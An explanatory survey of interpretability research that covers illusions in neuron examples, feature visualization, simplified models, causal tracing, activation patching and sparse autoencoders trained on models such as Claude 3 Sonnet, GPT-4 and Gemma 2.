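The simplest way to interpret a neuron in a language model is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the activation at the marker BERT places at the start of each sentence. The apparent meaning of neuron 221 changed with the dataset. The top questions from the website Quora all asked what a song meant, which suggested that the neuron was for song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, while those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

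To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Two annotators judged each set. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Both annotators also saw a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top examples for random directions in the activation space. A readable pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

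Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and the four datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space. The sentences that lie furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction encodes. A different dataset has different sentences at its edge, so the apparent pattern can change. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40 sets.

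Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single dataset, this held for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words, against 1.7 per cent by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, though this is still far more than would do so by chance. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find these directions, because each sentence involves many concepts.

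Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of neurons that predict a particular next token, drew its examples from a large mixture of text collections, and each set of examples came from at least two of them. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text. More varied data can reveal a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, but it cannot separate the neuron's meanings.

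### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualization is a method for image networks that doesn't depend on a dataset. It starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation of one unit. Researchers took the resulting picture to show what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that the picture can be unrelated to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

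They began by rigging a network. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and wired the units together roughly like this, with k a very large number:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. When the researchers modified every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, in this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

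A second trick needs no classifier, because visualizations push activations far above the levels photographs produce. The researchers gave another network, ResNet-50, extra units that stay inactive until activations reach those higher levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could use such tricks to deceive a regulator who audits its model with feature visualizations.

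Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for networks that had not been manipulated. If a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the network. On their similarity scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of an unaltered Inception-V1, visualizations scored close to 0. Some difference is reasonable, since a picture that isolates one decisive pattern leaves out the backgrounds that photographs of a class share. But the mismatch extended to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should activate units much as a photograph of one does. The check covered only visualizations of units in the last layer, whose correct meaning is known.

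Better optimization would not remove the problem, because a visualization finds the maximum of a function, and a maximum says little about the rest. Take two possible units with one input between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x¹⁰

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.7, f is 0.7 and g is about 0.03, so f is nearer its maximum and g is nearer its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no way of predicting a unit's activations from its two extremes can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. Like the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on complete attributions, this result concerns the worst case, so visualizations may still be informative about many real units.

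They advise using the pictures to form hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them, and running the similarity check on any new visualization method. They also recommend presenting real images alongside the pictures, although the BERT results show that real examples can mislead too.

### Simplified copies that diverge on new data

Activations have too many dimensions to plot, so researchers often simplify a model before they explain it. They may use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the few directions along which the activations vary most, keep only those, and work out what they encode. If the simplified model makes the same predictions as the original, the explanation seems to hold for both.

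In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified models still agree with the originals when the data change. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unclosed bracket, which the trained models did in their second attention layer. The researchers simplified the vectors that this layer uses to compute attention scores, either with SVD or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones, and then ran the altered models.

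On bracket structures from the training data, a simplified model using four SVD directions reproduced nearly all of the original model's predictions. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings with deeper nesting than any in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time. A simplified model with eight directions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled well. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

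Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading some over the others, caused the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

SVD selects directions by how much activations vary along them, but a direction with little variation can still matter. For example, one number in an activation might be 5 at odd depths and −5 at even depths, while another is one-tenth of the depth. Almost all the variation is in the first number. That number distinguishes depth 1 from depth 2, but depths 1 and 3 differ only in the second number, which a one-direction summary discards. Friedman and colleagues found something similar in their models, where the simplified versions preserved whether the depth was odd or even but lost the finer detail that the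 original used on harder strings.

The effect also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the gap was widest for repeated names. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to copy earlier text reduced agreement on these names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

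Computing the simplification from more varied data may narrow the gap, but a weak but important feature can still be lost. It is safer to compare the simplified model with the original on a different kind of data from the training set, since a main purpose of an explanation is to predict behaviour in new situations. All the models here were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole mechanism at once could cause larger errors.

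### Where a fact is and where to change it

Editing a model looked like a good way to confirm an explanation. If researchers have found where a model stores a fact, changing that place should change the fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to look for such places. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Random noise in the embeddings of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activation at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

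tracing effect = p("Seattle") with noise and the restored activation − p("Seattle") with noise

On average, the effects were largest in the early to middle MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer, and it worked well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each they traced the fact and then used ROME to insert a false answer at several different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

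rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edits generally did not score higher at layers with larger tracing effects, although they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

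Tracing predicts ROME's success poorly partly because that success varies little, with an average score above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. But tracing also did poorly when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing procedures and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task of no practical value.

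Their tentative explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing identifies which activations carry the fact when the model runs, but an edit may have the most effect somewhere else. This undermines a common form of validation, in which researchers change the component they have identified and take the resulting change in behaviour as proof that they identified the right one. They would also have to show that the same change fails elsewhere.

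Tracing helped to show that MLP activations at the last token of the subject are important for recalling facts, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is useless. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two models that were small even for 2023.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole component. If a model encodes a concept as a direction, they can replace the activation only along that direction. Let b be the activation in the current run, a the activation from another run, and v a direction of length 1. Then

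patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction v can change the output as expected through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The expected change is therefore not enough to show that v is where the model represents the concept.

For example, suppose a layer's activation is a pair of numbers (d, r). The number d is 1 when a feature is present in the text and −1 when it is absent. Later layers don't use d, so the output depends only on r, which is 0 for every real input. This layer therefore plays no part in how the network responds to the feature.

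Now patch from a run with the feature, a = (1, 0), into a run without it, b = (−1, 0), along v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections v·a and v·b are 1/√2 and −1/√2, and they differ by √2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1), so

patched activation = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output depends on r, which is now 1 instead of 0, so it changes as if the layer had passed on the feature, although r never varied in the data. Patching along d alone or copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), and patching along r alone leaves (−1, 0). In all three cases r stays at 0, so the output doesn't change. Only patching along the diagonal changes it, because this uses the difference in d to set r.

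Transformers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output, like d. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, that later heads use it to pick the other name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

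They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. They then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that the model favours the wrong name. The figures in brackets are the interchange accuracy, the share of cases in which the model switched names.

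| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there the researchers removed the part that the three main name-picking heads do not read.)

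The MLP results match the two-dimensional example. The learned direction has a clear effect, but most of it disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and copying the whole layer does nothing useful. In the residual stream, by contrast, the direction works almost as well without the part that the heads ignore. The patch also fails a randomization test, because Makelov and colleagues still found a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and its effect was stronger than before.

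The same idea may explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, which Hase and colleagues had observed but could not explain. ROME makes a very simple change to the weights of an MLP layer, and Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL its edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new pathway. Such an edit still changes the model, as an editing method is meant to, but its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

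The paper recommends that researchers who use patching to explain a model look for directions in the residual stream, where no other route bypasses the patch. It also recommends removing the disconnected part to see whether the effect remains, and comparing the result with that of patching the whole component.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who created DAS, replied within months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept the mathematics but object to calling the result an illusion. In their view, a direction can work partly through disconnected dimensions because of how the network spreads information over its neurons. Inputs produce variation in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually include some of them.

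Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network that their opponents had used. It has three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Both sides agree that the signal passes through h₃. Patching h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the correct output of 5. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, the output is only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects that direction.

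This counterexample depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the figure of 1.8 comes from using the shortened direction in a patching formula that assumes a length of 1. If we rescale the remaining direction to that length, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. But the supposedly illusory direction, which combines h₁ and h₂, then passes too, because only one direction in this network can affect the output and both become that direction after the removal. The toy network is too small to settle whether the test works.

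Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They read an interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since their own studies have reached about 85 per cent. They also point out that the measure based on preferences can be misleading, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the model still gives the same answer. That is true, but the example is extreme. In the actual task the right name was typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, so halving the preference is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would reverse the answer.

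The objection to their experiment on facts is stronger. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only insert the second answer, and would probably not work for other facts. The experiment on names does not have this weakness, because it tested each direction on new names and sentence templates.

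The two sides partly agree. Both think that DAS can find real structure. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they also found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, with an interchange accuracy of about 70 per cent, and found almost no signal in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also admit that calling something an illusion presupposes a true explanation, which nobody knows how to define. They treat attention heads and MLP layers as the natural units of a model. If researchers could freely mix the activations of different components, the "illusory" direction could look like the meaningful one.

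Researchers still disagree about how to describe an MLP that has no overall effect on a task but contains directions that do. Either it takes no part in the task, or it contains two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely to hold in general, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain such directions, and it would be strange if all of them held signals that cancelled exactly. The result with random weights supports their view, since it suggests that the direction exists because of the layer's geometry, whether or not training gave the layer any role.

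*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the same problem without the word "illusion". It examines whether a patched activation resembles any that the network produces naturally. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 1) does not, and no average of natural activations could produce it, since r is 0 in all of them. The paper uses the term "hidden pathway" for anything that is inactive on natural data but affects behaviour during an intervention. Such a pathway can be harmless, but it can also undermine a claim about the mechanism the network ordinarily uses. An unnatural activation is therefore a reason for further checks but doesn't refute a result by itself.

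### Explanations that fit equally well

The remedies so far assume that a better experiment would leave one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards.

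One of their networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers searched for explanations in both of the usual ways. Starting from the network, they found many subsets of neurons that reproduced its output without error, and several consistent interpretations of a single subset. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found that both matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, each in several different places.

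XOR has only four possible inputs, so several explanations can easily fit. A large model receives far more varied inputs, but it also has far more parts in which to find a match, so its size does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness is necessary. Any explanation that lets someone reliably predict or control a model is enough for that purpose, but understanding how the model works requires stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that agree.

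Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that stricter criteria are hard to choose. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, an algorithm counts as an explanation of a network if some map connects the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activation. Researchers usually restrict this map to linear functions, but the definition does not require it. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

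One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations inside the network. The activation then identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. The match shows what the map can compute, even if the network doesn't compute those variables. In experiments on the task with two names, flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, and also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task.

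Keeping the map linear avoids this result, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. A linear map can also still give misleading results, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a random MLP was as simple as a linear map can be. In the experiments with flexible maps, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may be informative about the network in a way that the accuracy score is not. Nobody has yet found a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

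## Why sparse autoencoders were adopted

Individual neurons in language models rarely seemed to represent one recognizable thing. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find parts that were easier to interpret, and in less than a year they went from testing SAEs on very small language models to applying one to GPT-4.

### More concepts than neurons

One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The activation of a polysemantic neuron like these doesn't by itself show which kind of input caused it.

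*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation, which later work challenged, for why neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to many features. It assumes that a network represents each feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have neurons, so each neuron contributes to many features. The features then interfere, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, because overlapping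 features seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition can therefore arise from ordinary training, but the researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

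Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, and Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. The average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though no directions overlap.

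Bricken and colleagues had tried to build models without superposition, and this result helped persuade them that the approach would not produce readable neurons. They decided to leave the model unchanged and look for feature directions in its activations after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Sparse versions are older than today's language models, and *Position* (2025) mentions some from 2011 and 2014 that learned to detect edges in images. For a language model, the input is an activation x. The SAE has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than x has entries. Each direction, together with its strength on the current input, is a latent. (Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE learned and what the model represents.)

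The encoder computes the strength of each latent i from learned weights wᵢ and a learned constant bᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The value inside the brackets is the latent's pre-activation. The decoder then adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus another learned constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the same arrangement to represent three colours:

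d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The first neuron contributes to all three features and the second to two, so neither can be interpreted on its own. Suppose the SAE has learned these directions, its encoder uses them as weights, and all its constants are zero. If only the second feature is present, with a strength of 2, the activation is x = 2d₂ = (−1, √3). The three pre-activations are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, so only the second latent is active, and the decoder reconstructs x exactly as 2d₂.

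If the first and second features are both present with a strength of 2, the activation is (1, √3) and the pre-activations are 1, 1 and −2. The right two latents activate, but each at half its true strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as x. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can overlap far less, but the method still depends on few features being present at once.

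In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand. The SAE learns them from millions or billions of activations by minimizing

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, without setting more strengths to zero.

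Training requires no labels, so an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to search for. The training loss also does not depend on how later layers use the activation, so Bricken and colleagues could use the latents' effects on those layers as a separate check. They chose an SAE over more powerful algorithms for finding sparse directions partly because a powerful algorithm might extract features that the model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers.

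Two numbers describe an SAE's shape. Dictionary size is the total number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on a token.

The L1 penalty depends on a latent's strength as well as its presence, so it causes the SAE to underestimate that strength. This side effect is called shrinkage. If the true strength is 2 and the penalty coefficient λ is 0.4, the SAE minimizes (2 − f)² + 0.4f, and the best value of the estimated strength f is 1.8. Later designs avoid shrinkage.

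*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK SAEs to GPT-4. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty and the researcher can choose L0 directly. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 when its feature is present and 0.3, because of interference, when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets the false 0.3 through. Lowering the latent's constant by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the correct value to 1.7, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and keeps the 2. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs by penalizing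 L0 itself. Because L0 is a count, it changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they had to estimate one. On Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions were at least as accurate as those of TopK SAEs with the same L0.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, the tendency of latents to split as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, they found three, one for its letters, one for its digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The last was a real distinction they had not expected, but splitting also makes the list of concepts depend on the chosen dictionary size. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next, and each must reconstruct the activation without using the larger ones. This encourages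 the smallest dictionary to learn general concepts and leaves the detail to the rest.

### From small models to GPT-4

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. To compare latents with other directions, they used a dictionary with twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and an automated score from OpenAI. A language model reads text on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and uses it to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

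The latents scored far better on average than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Scores also varied between latents. The first five in one dictionary, listed without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. In sentences where a model must choose between two names, patching a few latents changed the output as much as patching a larger number of directions from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a scalable method that needs no labels can resolve superposition, which was a strong claim given that their evidence came from such small models.

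A month later, Bricken and colleagues published a closer study of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. One team member rated the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of activation strengths because top examples alone can mislead, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown for BERT. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

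"Towards Monosemanticity" examined individual latents in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. Forcing this latent to its maximum made the model write Arabic script. The most closely matching neuron responded to a mixture of languages. An SAE trained on a second model, with a different random seed, contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent.

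As a randomization test, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. This was encouraging, although they judged the result by inspection. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

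Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the method would work on a model people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in code. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and suppressing it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

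These demonstrations did much to raise expectations. The researchers had interpreted each latent from text where it was active and then tested it in text where it was not, so agreement between the interpretation and the test result is evidence for the interpretation. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range the model normally produces, and an intervention can work through a pathway that is usually dormant, as Makelov and colleagues had shown for patching. Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, bias and the pursuit of power, but warned against reading much into them, since a model can represent lying without lying. They acknowledged having no rigorous way to tell whether the latents captured the model's computations. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

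Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the proportion of dead latents to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4. They showed that reconstruction error falls predictably as dictionaries grow. Larger dictionaries also did better on most of their other measures, including a test of whether any latent tracked a known property, such as sentiment, in each of 61 labelled datasets. These results suggested that more computing power might fix the remaining faults. But the team also reported that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

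Few outside the large companies could afford such training. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. They covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Each SAE had between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, and together they had more than 30 million. Training them took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. The main contribution of the release was to let anyone study a fairly capable model without first training an SAE. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 for the Gemma 3 models (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

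### What the standard measures missed

Researchers judged progress by indirect measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 65 per cent. The measure can't show whether the missing part matters, and in the bracket models that Friedman and colleagues simplified, directions with little variance decided the hardest cases. In Gemma Scope, SAEs at different places within a layer left similar shares of the variance unexplained. Yet the errors harmed the model's predictions more in the residual stream, on which all later layers depend.

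L0 measures sparsity, but a low L0 doesn't mean that the active latents correspond to separate concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, so it would score well on both explained variance and L0 while revealing no structure.

Automated interpretability scores assess meaning more directly, but a description that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score because it covers every case where the unit is active, even though it also covers many where the unit is inactive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considered the scores useful alongside measures that need less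 compute, but warned of systematic biases. A good score also doesn't show that training created the pattern, a weakness that *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later demonstrated.

Researchers also replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They often reported the result as "loss recovered":

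loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The loss with zeros is measured by replacing the whole activation with zeros. When the activation is the residual stream, this ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE 2.5 and the loss with zeros 12, the SAE recovers 95 per cent. By this measure, the SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent. But Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted. They found it would take 10 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

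In 2024 the researcher Lucius Bushnaq warned that the problem was general. He estimated that inserting one of the best available SAEs at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The figure for GPT-4 was the best he knew of. He thought many people outside the field had missed how much performance was lost because papers reported losses on a linear scale. Each further improvement in a good model takes much more training than the last, so a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a mechanism through several layers would require several SAEs, and their errors could add up.

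He extrapolated his estimate from the relation between training and loss, and few papers gave enough information for the conversion, so he could not rule out better results elsewhere. He also noted that accurate reconstruction isn't enough, since a model's own neurons reproduce its activations perfectly. Other researchers accepted that the losses were large but suspected SAEs could still be useful, and proposed judging them by how much they helped with practical tasks.

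## Sparse autoencoders against known answers and random baselines

An SAE that loses part of an activation could still describe the rest correctly, with each latent standing for a concept the model uses. This is hard to test because nobody has a list of a large model's concepts. From 2024, some researchers chose cases where they knew the answer, such as the spelling of a word or features they had put into artificial data. Others compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had less to learn, because either the model they were trained on or part of the SAE was random.

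### A latent with unexplained exceptions

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter, because it is easy to check whether such a latent is right. Some latents seemed to detect a given letter but stayed inactive on certain words starting with that letter, for no obvious reason. On each of those words, a latent for the word itself was active instead. They called this feature absorption and showed that the SAE's training objective rewards it.

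Suppose a model has a direction a for "starts with S" and a direction b for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation is a on "sun" and a + b on "snake". The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active on "snake". But another dictionary works just as well:

latent 1: encoder weights a − b, direction a

latent 2: encoder weights b, direction a + b

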